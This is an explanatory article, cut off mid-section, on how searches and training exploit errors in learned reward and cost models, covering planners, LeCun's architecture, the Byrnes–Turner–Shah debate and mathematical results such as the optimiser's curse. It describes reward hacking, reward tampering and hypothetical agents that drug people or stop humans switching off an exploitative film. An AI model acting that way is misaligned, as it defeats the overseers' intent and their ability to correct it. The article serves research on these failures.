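# Inputs Optimised Against Learned Reward and Cost Models: Why Robustness Far from the Training Data Remains Unsolved

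## What a learned evaluator is, and how a search can exploit it

A learned evaluator is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to something, such as a written answer, an image or a robot's plan, while another process maximises that score. The other process may be a planner, which searches for the plan with the best score, or a training run, which adjusts a second model until its outputs score well. If the score measures how bad something is, it is called a cost, and the process minimises it. Developers use learned evaluators to train chatbots and game-playing programs and to steer robots.

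An evaluator's accuracy depends on its training data, and a search can reach inputs far from that data. Some of these inputs score well because they are good, and others because the evaluator overrates them. A search guided only by the score treats both alike. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) describes how an agent whose task is to maximise a learned measure of value has an incentive to find and exploit any error in that measure. The agent's ordinary effort to score well can therefore have the effect of an attack on the evaluator, even when no hostile outsider is involved.

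### Why designers learn the score

Most tasks, unlike Atari games, do not come with a score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be computed from the robot's sensor readings, and nobody knows how to write a good formula for it. A rough formula often produces behaviour that satisfies the formula but is not what the person who wrote it wanted.

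A person can usually tell a clean table from a dirty one. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, build a research programme on this ability. They assume that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough from feedback, and that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it. The reward model learns what to achieve, and a separate agent learns how to achieve it. This also saves labour, because the reward model supplies most of the feedback. Christiano and colleagues trained agents with human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environment.

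The feedback usually takes the form of comparisons. A person watches two video clips of a second or two each, or reads two answers to the same question, and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, links those choices to scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two items, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three points gives 95%. Similarly, the gap between two players' chess ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model's weights until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made. For text, developers often start from a pretrained language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The comparisons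 determine only the differences between scores, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself.

The comparisons also cover only the kinds of things people were shown. The network has to extrapolate for everything else, and Leike and colleagues warn that machine-learning models typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs from their training distribution.

### A robot that plans by predicted cost

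*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) studies how planners go wrong on several tasks. One of them, in which a simulated robot arm has to move a cube to the place shown in a goal image, illustrates most of what matters in this section.

An encoder network turns the camera image into a long list of numbers, the state. A world model takes the current state and a proposed block of five actions and predicts the next state. Five such predictions in a row cover a plan of 25 actions. The cost of the plan is the distance between the last predicted state and the encoded goal image. The planner proposes many action sequences, predicts the cost of each and chooses one with a low predicted cost. The distance formula is fixed, but learned networks produce the states it compares, so the predicted cost can be wrong in all the ways a learned score can.

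The prediction stops after 25 actions. To account for what happens after that, a designer can add a critic, a model that estimates from a state how much reward or cost is still to come. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines this quantity, called value, as the expected sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. Control engineers compute the same sum with costs in place of rewards.

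A robot can also act without searching, by using a policy, which is a model that maps a state directly to an action or to probabilities over actions. In the actor-critic methods that *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) surveys, the algorithm maintains both a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic), and uses the critic's estimates to improve the policy. These methods therefore optimise the policy against the critic during training, before the robot acts.

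To see whether low predicted cost meant success, Tian and colleagues ran the plans in the simulator and recomputed the cost from the image it produced. On a navigation task with a door between two rooms, more rounds of search kept lowering the predicted cost, but the share of plans that reached the goal rose to 56% after 11 rounds and then fell to 39% after 30. According to Tian and colleagues, this happens because a plan can have a low predicted cost either because it is good or because the world model underestimates its cost, and a longer search can gather more of the underestimated plans.

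They compare the planner with a program that alters an image until a classifier labels it a cat with high confidence. In their example, a standard classifier labels a mosaic of coloured blocks a tabby cat with probability 0.99. The robot's actions correspond to the pixels, and the predicted cost corresponds to the classifier's confidence.

Physical robots also plan this way. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) controls a real robot arm by searching for actions whose predicted outcome is close to a goal image, carrying out only the first action, then observing the result and planning again. It limits each candidate action to a movement of about 13 centimetres because larger movements were relatively unlike the training data, which gives the model a small defence against a planner that would exploit its errors.

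### Four ways to search

Best-of-n is the simplest search method. A program draws n candidates, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. With a language model, this could mean sampling 64 answers to a question and showing the user only the top-scoring one. The method doesn't change any model's weights, and it can return only what the generator would sometimes have produced anyway.

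Gradient ascent on the input uses the same mathematics as training. In training, an algorithm computes how a network's error would change with each weight, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Here, the algorithm keeps the weights fixed and computes how the score would change with each pixel, or with each number in an action sequence. It changes all of these values slightly in the direction that raises the score, then repeats. The method needs access to the evaluator's internals. It also needs continuous inputs, so text, which consists of discrete words, requires a workaround.

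The cross-entropy method needs only the scores. As *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning* (2020) describes it, the method samples a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, keeps the few with the lowest cost (the elite) and fits a new distribution to them. Each round thus samples closer to the candidates that scored well in the previous one. The planner in Tian and colleagues' experiments samples 300 action sequences and keeps 30 in each of 30 rounds, so it scores 9,000 candidates for one plan. It returns the mean of the final distribution, while the version in *Sample-Efficient and Smooth Cross-Entropy Method Model Predictive Control Using Deterministic Samples* (2025) returns the best single sample. The method was first used to estimate the probabilities of rare events, and *RoboJEPA* (2026) lists it among the widely used methods for robot planning with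 learned world models.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy produces an output, the evaluator scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. After enough repetitions, the policy produces such outputs directly. Leike and colleagues reproduce a result from Atari games in which the reward model's score rose while the real game score collapsed as a new agent trained against a frozen reward model. Christiano and colleagues had found that collecting fresh comparisons during training kept the policy from exploiting such weaknesses, but this required people to keep providing comparisons.

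Developers of language models commonly add a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy, typically the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. They measure the drift by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, they draw outputs from the new policy, take the logarithm of each output's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference, and average the results. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. If the new policy always gives one answer that the reference gave once in a thousand times, the divergence is the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9. Training then maximises the average reward minus a constant times this divergence, an objective that Liu and colleagues set out in full. The divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, but not whether it has improved.

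Each of the four methods has a setting that controls how strongly it optimises the score: the number of candidates, the number of steps or rounds, or how far the policy may move. The general term for this setting is optimisation pressure.

### Errors that a search finds

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the data from which a model learned. The model may handle such an input well or badly. An adversarial example is an input optimised to make a model err. Much of the research considers only tiny changes to an input that the model had handled correctly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object to this narrow focus and describe a range of cases, from changes that no human could detect to inputs that the attacker may choose without constraint.

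An optimised anomaly lies towards the unconstrained end of that range. It is an OOD input, found by search, that an evaluator scores far above its true value, meaning its worth by the designer's standard. A search can find such inputs without targeting the evaluator's errors, because it maximises the score and some high scores are overestimates.

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) reports an early and clear case of a search exploiting a learned evaluator. The network misclassified only 0.94% of handwritten digits in testing. An evolutionary search started with images of random noise, altered them at random and kept the ones the network most confidently classed as a digit. In fewer than 50 generations, every run had produced images that looked nothing like digits but that the network classed as digits with at least 99.99% confidence.

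The 0.94% is an error rate on ordinary data. The network sometimes mistakes a badly written 4 for a 9, and testing it on examples held back from training estimates how often it makes such mistakes. A user whose digits come from the same source can expect about the same rate.

Errors on random unusual inputs are harder to count, because nobody has a representative sample of such inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues list stop signs that a driving system might see on a shirt, on an open gate or upside down in a traffic officer's hand. Whether such inputs occur doesn't depend on the score the model gives them. The harm depends on how often they occur, and an error may make an input look worse than it is as easily as it may make it look better.

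An error's rarity gives much less protection when a search selects inputs by their score. Suppose the world model badly underestimates the cost of one action sequence in 10,000. A robot that picked a sequence at random would almost never encounter the error. A planner that drew 9,000 sequences independently would have about a 59% chance of drawing at least one such sequence, and would choose it if its predicted cost was the lowest in the batch. The cross-entropy method would then sample its next batch nearby. A test on held-out data could miss the fault. Gilmer and colleagues make the same point about learned functions in general, and connect adversarial examples to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target.

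A search can exploit an evaluator's errors only on inputs that the search can produce. As Leike and colleagues point out, an agent in a complex environment cannot feed its reward model arbitrary images, and has to bring about a situation that produces them. A language model does not face this constraint, because the reward model directly scores the text it writes.

Tampering differs from an optimised anomaly, in which the evaluator's unaltered code runs as designed on an input that arrives by the normal route. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and colleagues (2019) point out that a reward function is software running on a machine, so an agent might alter its source code or its output, or influence the feedback that trains it. Leike and colleagues add that an agent might tamper with the observations that reach the reward model or the memory register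 that holds the reward. Their example is the game *Super Mario World*, in which a player can execute arbitrary code from inside the game and so could in theory set any score. Better security protects against tampering but does not correct an inaccurate evaluator, and improving the evaluator's accuracy does not help once an agent can overwrite the result.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

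Evidence about optimised anomalies comes in several forms, which support different conclusions. An argument from an agent's design, such as the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's about agents that plan against their own learned critics, can identify a failure before anyone has built the system. It cannot establish how often the failure will happen, and its reliability depends on how accurately it describes the future design. A theorem holds whenever its assumptions hold, but real evaluators may not have the kind of errors it assumes.

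An experimenter can measure the gap between score and true value if they have an independent way to determine the true value. Tian and colleagues used a simulator. When a search finds gibberish that a reward model scores highly, a human reader is enough. Such an experiment shows that the failure occurs, and how large it is, in the system tested and under the search used. Other models and searches may behave differently.

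One successful attack proves that a defence can fail, but surviving a trial shows only that the defence withstood the attacks somebody tried. Gilmer and colleagues recall that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke many published methods for detecting adversarial examples. A trial should therefore be weighted by how hard the search adapted to the defence.

Developers' reports on their own training runs and products show that a failure occurs in systems people use. But developers choose what to publish, and they seldom have a clean measure of true value. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a bad output got a high score because the reward model scored it wrongly or because the human raters liked outputs of that kind.

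## Arguments from the design of agents

In June 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, published *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper that outlines an agent built around a world model, a cost model and a planner. LeCun intended the design to make machines more capable, and has also presented it as a way to make them controllable. Critics replied that the planner's search would favour plans whose cost the model underestimates.

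### LeCun's architecture

A perception module and a world model supply the states, as in Tian and colleagues' robot planner. A cost module then reduces each state to one number, which LeCun likens to discomfort. Meta's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* divides this module into a hard-wired intrinsic cost and a trainable critic. The intrinsic cost measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the robot or a breach of a built-in rule, and the critic predicts future values of the intrinsic cost.

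Write IC for the intrinsic cost, TC for the trainable critic and Pred for the world model. The planner looks for the actions a[0], a[1], ..., a[T−1] that minimise

C(s[0]) + C(s[1]) + ... + C(s[T]), where C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s) and s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).

In slides for an April talk, LeCun (2022) specifies that every cost module is differentiable, so the planner can use gradient methods as well as trial and error. The slides also use the planner's solutions as training targets for a policy, so that the agent can later act without searching. If the planner has found a plan whose cost the module underestimates, the policy will learn to reproduce that plan.

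LeCun's paper lists drives that the intrinsic cost might contain. The cost could be low when a legged robot stands up, has a full battery or meets something new. Social drives could lower the cost when people praise the robot or feel joy nearby, and raise it when they are in pain. In this design, nobody, including the agent, may modify the intrinsic cost, so that behaviour does not drift. A sensor can measure a battery's charge, but no sensor measures joy, so this part of the "hard-wired" cost would probably have to be a frozen learned model.

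### Byrnes's two generalisation problems

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, objected in 2023 that the paper does not explain how to compute the social drives. He tried to supply an explanation himself, but acknowledged that LeCun might have had something else in mind.

In his version, developers record video from the robot's camera as it moves at random. They pay people to rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether people nearby feel joy, whether the robot has human company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain. They add up the ratings, with a negative weight on pain, and train a network to predict the total. Then they freeze the network and build it into the intrinsic cost, so that a high "prosociality" score means a low cost.

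Even a network that reproduced the raters' answers perfectly could reward terrible behaviour. Byrnes imagines an agent that straps people into beds and drips morphine and heroin into them until they deliriously thank it for continuing. These people are in company, appear joyful, are full of praise and feel no pain. The fault lies in the five questions, so better generalisation would not fix it.

The frozen score also has to generalise from the labelled frames to everything the agent may see later. Suppose that films of happy people raise the score, because the network responds to a face on a screen as it does to a face in the room. The agent begins to make its own films. While adjusting settings in the editing software, it comes across a texture that raises the score far above its normal range, and it plays the result on a loop. The agent then has a reason to stop anyone who tries to switch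 the film off.

The critic, by contrast, has to generalise from situations whose cost the agent has experienced to plans that the agent has only considered. An agent able to invent new technology could consider actions that would change the world in unprecedented ways, and the critic would have to score those too. If it gives one strange plan far too low a cost, a search for low-cost plans will tend to find that plan. The agent would then rate the plan as a brilliant solution, even though a programmer would say it exploits a flaw in the critic. Byrnes calls both problems adversarial because the agent's own search produces the difficult inputs.

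Mistakes by the critic are easier to correct than mistakes in the intrinsic cost. If the agent carries out an overrated plan, the intrinsic cost is higher than the critic predicted, and the critic can learn from the difference unless the plan has done irreparable harm. But the intrinsic cost really is low while the film plays, so the critic correctly learns that making such films lowers the cost. A person could notice the mistake, but LeCun's design rules out changing the intrinsic cost.

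The film also weakens a protection that Leike and colleagues had described, namely that an agent in a complex environment cannot feed its reward model arbitrary images. An agent with a screen and editing software can come close to doing so.

One commenter pointed out that LeCun's intrinsic cost receives the agent's internal state rather than camera pixels. Byrnes granted that the intrinsic cost might then generalise better. But people would have to label internal states they cannot read, and the meaning of those states could shift because the perception module would keep learning while the intrinsic cost stayed frozen.

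Another possible fix is to penalise the agent for plans unlike anything in its experience. Byrnes sees some promise in this, but expects the obvious versions to severely impair the agent's ability to learn and do research.

His argument about the frozen score depends on his reconstruction of a few sentences in LeCun's paper. The argument about the critic requires much less guesswork, because LeCun explicitly proposes a trained critic and a planner that minimises its output. Tian and colleagues have already shown a similar failure with a learned world model, in which their navigation planner reached its goal less often after a long search.

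### Agents that maximise a grade

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, examined the same difficulty in two essays in late 2022. He considered a design in which an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them, for instance by how many diamonds they would produce. Developers might hope to build a good grader and then train the actor to propose plans that score highly.

If the training succeeds completely, the actor proposes whatever plan gets the highest grade, and diamonds matter only as a means of raising that grade. If a bizarre plan would score higher than any plan to build a diamond factory, the actor proposes the bizarre plan. This could happen without any tampering with the grader, and even if the grade were hypothetical, such as the rating Albert Einstein would give a plan after long thought.

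Turner relates the problem to the optimiser's curse. When someone uses imperfect estimates to choose the best of several options, the estimate for the chosen option tends to be too high, and this bias grows with the number of options. Turner expects the curse to be worst in a search over all possible plans, because that search includes the plans that would most confuse the grader.

He illustrates an alternative with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. At first the son studies. As he grows cleverer, he notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher, so spending time near the gym teacher earns him slightly better grades. Eventually he discovers that writing strange symbols on a blackboard and tilting his head at 63 degrees makes his model of his mother return a grade of 10 million instead of the usual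 8 or 9. If she had made him care about hard work itself, the symbols would be useless to him, because they don't get any work done.

Turner also describes how the second boy might think when he finds his friends at the school gate talking about the video game *Fortnite*. He wants to work hard and predicts that the conversation will leave him daydreaming in mathematics, so he asks a classmate about a homework problem and walks away. He makes this plan without searching for the one he would rate most highly. On this account, a value is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. An agent with such values can still fool itself, but it has no reason to seek out plans that would fool it, and a clever agent would try to avoid them.

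A smaller search is also less likely to include a badly overrated plan. Turner says that he usually considers at most three plans. If one plan in 10,000 is badly overrated, three random draws have only about a 0.03% chance of including one, far lower than the chance for a planner that makes thousands of draws. But people do not draw their plans at random. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that something has already selected those few plans, and that anyone arguing for safety has to explain why the selection was safe.

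### The dispute over holding values

Byrnes thought that Turner's contrast depended on ignoring the programmer. Suppose that a programmer wants an agent to value diamonds, but the agent's learned concept of a diamond differs slightly from the programmer's. The agent finds an easy way to make many things that fit its own concept. The programmer sees this as exploiting an edge case. The agent detects no error, because its own concept determines what counts as one, so a wish to avoid fooling itself would not prevent the exploit.

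Shah made a related objection with a third child, who has learned to value challenging work instead of hard work and good behaviour. This child keeps enrolling in harder courses, and their grades fall. Similarly, a trainer might reward a plan that produced only pictures of diamonds because the pictures looked real, and the agent could then learn to value pictures. To instil the right value, the trainer has to judge the agent's plans accurately during training, which is the problem Turner wanted to avoid.

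This objection matters especially for reinforcement learning. Turner distinguished an agent that pursues high grades from one that was merely shaped by them, but the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more probable in both cases. Even if the trained agent has values of its own, the evaluator's errors can influence which values it acquires.

Charles Foster, who defended Turner's position, answered that developers of a grade-maximising agent must both aim it at the grader and make the grader impossible to exploit. An agent that values diamonds needs only a correct concept of diamonds that controls its decisions. It may sometimes mistake cubic zirconia for diamond, but it will work to improve its own judgement. Shah replied that both designs depend on accurate evaluation of what the model does, so a method that solved this for one might also solve it for the other.

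The cryptographer Wei Dai objected that people hold values of the kind Turner describes, yet still invent or join cults and adopt crazy ideologies. Dai argued that an AI as competent as a whole society might have to search through as many ideas as a society does, and could encounter as many dangerous ones. Turner replied that other people had usually optimised such ideas to win converts, but he raised his estimate of how common dangerous ideas are. Another commenter imagined the hard-working boy asking a friend to operate on his brain to improve his concentration. Turner accepted that the boy could make such a mistake, but maintained that the boy would not be looking for it.

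The participants resolved some of their disagreement. In December 2022 Turner clarified that his criticism applies when the grade is the main or only thing an agent optimises, so it does not cover someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day and picks the one that sounds most fun. After a further conversation with Byrnes, Turner said that much of their apparent disagreement came from his own unclear writing. Foster conceded that the advantage of agents with values was not obvious, though he still thought them more promising. Shah, if forced to choose, leaned towards agents that maximise a grade, because people do not yet know exactly which values they would want to instil and a grader can favour plans that help them find out. Foster and Shah both saw tools for reading a model's reasoning as a leading candidate for evaluating it accurately.

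Byrnes later distinguished an agent whose algorithm grades its plans from an agent whose goal is to obtain high grades. Turner did not object to the first kind. Either kind can choose a plan that its grader overrates, because picking the highest-scoring plan favours overestimates whether or not the agent has a model of its own grader. Agents that hold values therefore avoid deliberately searching for the grader's errors, but they may still find one while searching for good plans.

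### When a main system exploits its helper

The nonprofit FAR AI extended the argument to alignment methods in general in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It calls the model that acts in the world the main system, and any model that helps to train or check it a helper. Exploitation becomes more likely if the main system's training or goals give it an incentive, and if it has the ability. Ability includes both computing power and information, which can range from a rough idea of the helper's methods, through the chance to submit queries, to full access to its weights. FAR AI rated five approaches by its own judgement:

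| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate between models | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation amplified by consulting copies of the model | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

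A reward model supplies the training signal, so training rewards an agent for exploiting the reward model's errors. Imitation creates less of this pressure because the agent only has to match its examples, but FAR AI expects imitation to reach only about human performance. A model that consults copies of itself has an incentive to avoid questions that would make them fail. But it also has detailed information about their weaknesses, and one bad answer could spread to every answer that depends on it. The pressure on an auditing tool is indirect. Developers who abandon training runs that fail the audit, or change the settings until one passes, select for models that pass, including any that exploit the tool's flaws.

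By these criteria, LeCun's planner has a strong incentive, because its purpose is to minimise the cost, and excellent information, because differentiable cost modules give it the gradients it needs. Its ability would depend on how long it searched and which actions it could take.

All this assumes that the helper has exploitable errors. FAR AI argued that every machine-learning system with a non-trivial task probably has them, citing an adversary its researchers had trained to play Go against KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo and was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Go is a demanding test in one respect, because Go programs are built to withstand an opponent, but the result doesn't establish that a planner would find equally damaging errors in a cost model.

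In 2023, FAR AI subjectively estimated a 20% chance that the robustness problem would be solved before transformative AI arrived, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. It counted the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, even if many smaller failures remained. FAR AI was more hopeful about alignment methods that would still work with a vulnerable helper, an approach it considered neglected.

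### Proposed safeguards for LeCun's design

Roman Leventov replied to Byrnes in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (H-JEPA is another name for LeCun's architecture). He proposes an "Altruism Controller" that would record how much social drives and self-interested ones, such as saving power, usually contribute to a plan's score. For example, saving power might normally contribute most when a robot works out how to open a cupboard, while human happiness might contribute most when it plans a day. The controller would make the agent reconsider if self-interest contributed unusually strongly to a plan for the day, or if the situation was new.

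A planner would then have to find plans that passed both the controller and the cost module. This might be harder, but the controller would be another model with its own errors, and Leventov acknowledges that it could fail or that the robot could tamper with it. He also suggests adding components to the critic that judge whether a plan's ethics, physics, psychology and so on are sound. Byrnes replied that he had no idea how to turn this into code, even for one person's view of sound reasoning.

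In talks since 2023, LeCun has called his approach objective-driven AI and has proposed guardrail objectives, which are fixed terms in the cost function that constrain the agent whatever its task. He presents this as safer than training a chatbot to behave, because users cannot override the planner's constraints with a prompt. This is an advantage where a formula can express the constraint, such as a limit on the force a robot's arm can apply. But a guardrail against frightening or deceiving people would need a learned model to recognise fear or deception, and the planner could find plans that this model wrongly approved.

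*Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses models that assign low energy, a kind of cost, to inputs near the training data and higher energy elsewhere. Minimising such an energy could help keep a planner near that data. LeCun also wants future systems to predict how reliable their own predictions are and to use this to guide curiosity, by trying actions whose outcomes are uncertain and learning from the results. A cautious planner would need the opposite rule for dangerous actions, avoiding them when their outcomes are uncertain. LeCun expects people to keep directing such systems, even ones that outperform them at individual problems, as a supervisor directs able research students.

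### Animals and people with fixed drives

People cannot rewrite their innate drives, and most people manage to live with others. Byrnes considers this a decent argument that a safe design exists, but not an explanation of how to build one. He guesses that describing the human equivalent of the intrinsic cost would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode, and says nobody knows what those lines are. He adds that human kindness may depend on growing up in a human body among other people, which developers could hardly reproduce for a machine.

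Animals' innate responses can go badly wrong on artificial inputs. Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen found that they pecked even more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. He also described oystercatchers that tried to sit on a giant artificial egg rather than their own. Ethologists call such objects supernormal stimuli. They resemble optimised anomalies because the animal responds most strongly to something useless to it, but the experimenter designed them.

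In 2019 Carlos Ponce, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues recorded from neurons in the visual cortex of macaques while a genetic algorithm altered the inputs to an image generator, keeping the images that made a neuron fire most. The resulting images made neurons fire more strongly than large numbers of natural photographs did. In the same year Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used an artificial network as a model of the monkey visual system, and synthesised images that raised activity at chosen sites above the level that natural images produced.

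These results show that search can push parts of a biological brain outside their natural range, but not that the brain made a mistake. A neuron's firing rate is not a judgement of how good something is, and the monkeys did not seek out the images or change their goals because of them.

A 2023 study by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo comes closer, because its participants reported what they saw. Small changes to photographs hardly affected their answers when the changes were computed from ordinary image classifiers. Changes of the same size computed from adversarially trained classifiers often did, and could steer people towards a category the researchers had chosen. Human perception is therefore less stable than many researchers had assumed. But the study covers only how people name objects in slightly altered photographs, whereas Byrnes's argument concerns arbitrary inputs and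 what an agent pursues.

Leventov gives examples closer to motivation. He points to social media, pornography, destructive ideologies and cults, which all engage drives that evolved in their absence. He concludes that people have not solved the problem either. He doubts there is an easy fix for individuals, and argues that societies should address the problem through governance and the design of incentives.

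People also have protections that LeCun's agent might lack. They cannot compute the gradient of their own drives, cannot easily generate any experience they like, and compare only a few plans at a time. Byrnes points out that he is not trying to get heroin, even though it would strongly activate his innate reward system. A powerful stimulus affects people's plans only if they expect it to be worth pursuing, and someone who foresees addiction may avoid the first dose. An artificial critic might learn similar caution, but an agent that could test thousands of stimuli against a copy of its own cost module would not have the limits that protect people.

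### From an incentive to a failure

A planner's incentive turns into a failure only if the evaluator overrates some plan that the agent can carry out, the search reaches that plan, the overestimate is large enough for it to outscore the best truly good plan, and nobody notices in time. Byrnes stipulates each of these conditions in his film story, which is legitimate in an example but leaves their probabilities open. Turner's confidence of about 95% that nobody would train a grader secure against an actor of comparable intelligence was also a personal judgement.

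The amount of harm is a separate unknown. Two agents can have the same error in the same frozen network, but one that plays a strange film on a loop wastes electricity, while one that stops people from switching the film off is far more dangerous. The difference depends on what else the agent can do, which an argument about its incentives does not determine.

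## Mathematical results on optimising an imperfect evaluator

Suppose a program generates candidate answers whose true values follow a standard normal distribution, so the average is 0 and about one candidate in 740 exceeds +3. The evaluator scores every candidate correctly except for one kind of junk, which makes up one candidate in 10,000. Junk has a true value of −5, but the evaluator gives it +10. In practice, best-of-n therefore chooses junk whenever the n candidates include any, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

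| Candidates drawn (n) | Chance of choosing junk | Average score of the choice | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | +2.6 | +2.4 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | +3.9 | +2.5 |
| 10,000 | 63% | +7.7 | −1.7 |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | +10.0 | −5.0 |

The average true value peaks at about +2.7 with some 400 candidates. After that it falls, while the average score keeps rising.

Ordinary testing would probably not reveal the flaw. A developer who checked the evaluator on 1,000 random candidates would have a 90% chance of missing it. The correlation between score and true value across all candidates is also 0.99. The flaw causes harm only because the evaluator scores junk above everything else. If it gave junk +2 instead of +10, best-of-n with 10,000 candidates would almost never choose junk, because the best ordinary candidate would typically score nearly +4.

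### The optimiser's curse

Selection also favours much smaller errors, which is the effect Turner had in mind when he cited the optimiser's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that it occurs even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the option with the highest true value. Then

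estimate(A) − true(A) ≥ estimate(A) − true(B) ≥ estimate(B) − true(B).

The left inequality holds because B is truly at least as good as A, and the right one holds because A's estimate is at least as high as B's. B is the same option however the estimates turn out, so its error averages zero. The average error of the chosen option, A, is therefore zero or positive.

If all the options are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors, the average overestimate is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. It shrinks when one option is clearly better than the others, because noise then changes the choice less often. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, found that it shrinks more slowly than they had first calculated. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, they corrected the average overestimate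 from 0.22 to 0.54.

Errors that the options share do less harm. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options, each equally likely to be overestimated or underestimated by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so on average the chosen option looks better than it is. If both estimates always err in the same direction, the overestimates and underestimates cancel out on average. Similarly, an evaluator that adds two points to every answer will still choose the right one, because only errors that raise some candidates above others affect a search.

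The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate and need not involve a bad decision. The problem comes from "selecting on choices that look good" (Gelman, 2026, *The optimizer's curse*). If independent normal errors of equal size affect every candidate, the highest-scoring candidate is still the best choice, and drawing more candidates still improves the choice on average. In the junk example, however, a larger search makes the choice itself worse.

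Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation. Suppose that true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and that an estimate has an independent normal error with variance s. The expected true value is the estimate divided by 1 + s. A plan that scores 6 with an error variance of 1 has an expected true value of 3, while a plan that scores 10 with an error variance of 9 has an expected true value of 1. A planner given both variances would choose the first plan despite its lower score. But Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probability distributions are supposed to come from. This is a serious difficulty for a learned evaluator, because its developers don't know how its errors are distributed on unfamiliar inputs.

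### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors

Whether further search helps depends on how often large errors occur. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. A variable is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Power laws and lognormal distributions are heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

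When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed variables is very large, usually only one of them is extreme. Suppose a candidate's score is its true value plus an independent error, where the true value is normal with variance 1 and the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for every x above 1. Candidates that score above 20 have an average true value of only about 0.15, because almost all of them have ordinary true values and huge errors. If the errors were also normal with variance 1, scores above 20 would be extremely rare, but the average true value of candidates with such scores would be about 10.

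Kwa and colleagues prove a general version for a search that accepts only candidates whose score exceeds a threshold. They assume that error and true value are independent. If the errors are heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense) and the tail of true value is sufficiently lighter, the average true value of accepted candidates eventually returns to that of unselected ones as the threshold rises. If the tail of the errors falls faster than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit. The researchers call the first outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", although the selected candidates are on average no better or worse than random ones.

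Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models seem to violate it. The junk example also violates it, because only candidates with a true value of −5 receive the error. That error never exceeds 15 points, so its tail is as light as possible. A large enough search would find an ordinary candidate with a true value above +10, but this would take around 10²³ draws. An evaluator can therefore satisfy a favourable result about the limit of infinite search and still fail at every practical scale.

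Assuming unbiased errors instead of independent ones doesn't work either. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, true value is standard normal, and the evaluator makes errors only on candidates whose true value is between −1 and +1. Those errors are normal with mean zero and variance 4. Candidates with very high scores then come almost entirely from this mediocre group, because a large error is much more likely than an equally large true value. Kwa and colleagues state that the average true value tends to 0 as the threshold rises. The correct limit is 1, the top of the mediocre range, but they are still right that further selection stops producing better candidates.

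### What a KL penalty can guarantee

Developers hope a KL penalty will keep a policy close enough to its reference model for the reward model to remain accurate. Under the objective that Liu and colleagues set out, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each output by exp(reward/coefficient), then rescales the results to sum to 1. The coefficient sets the strength of the penalty.

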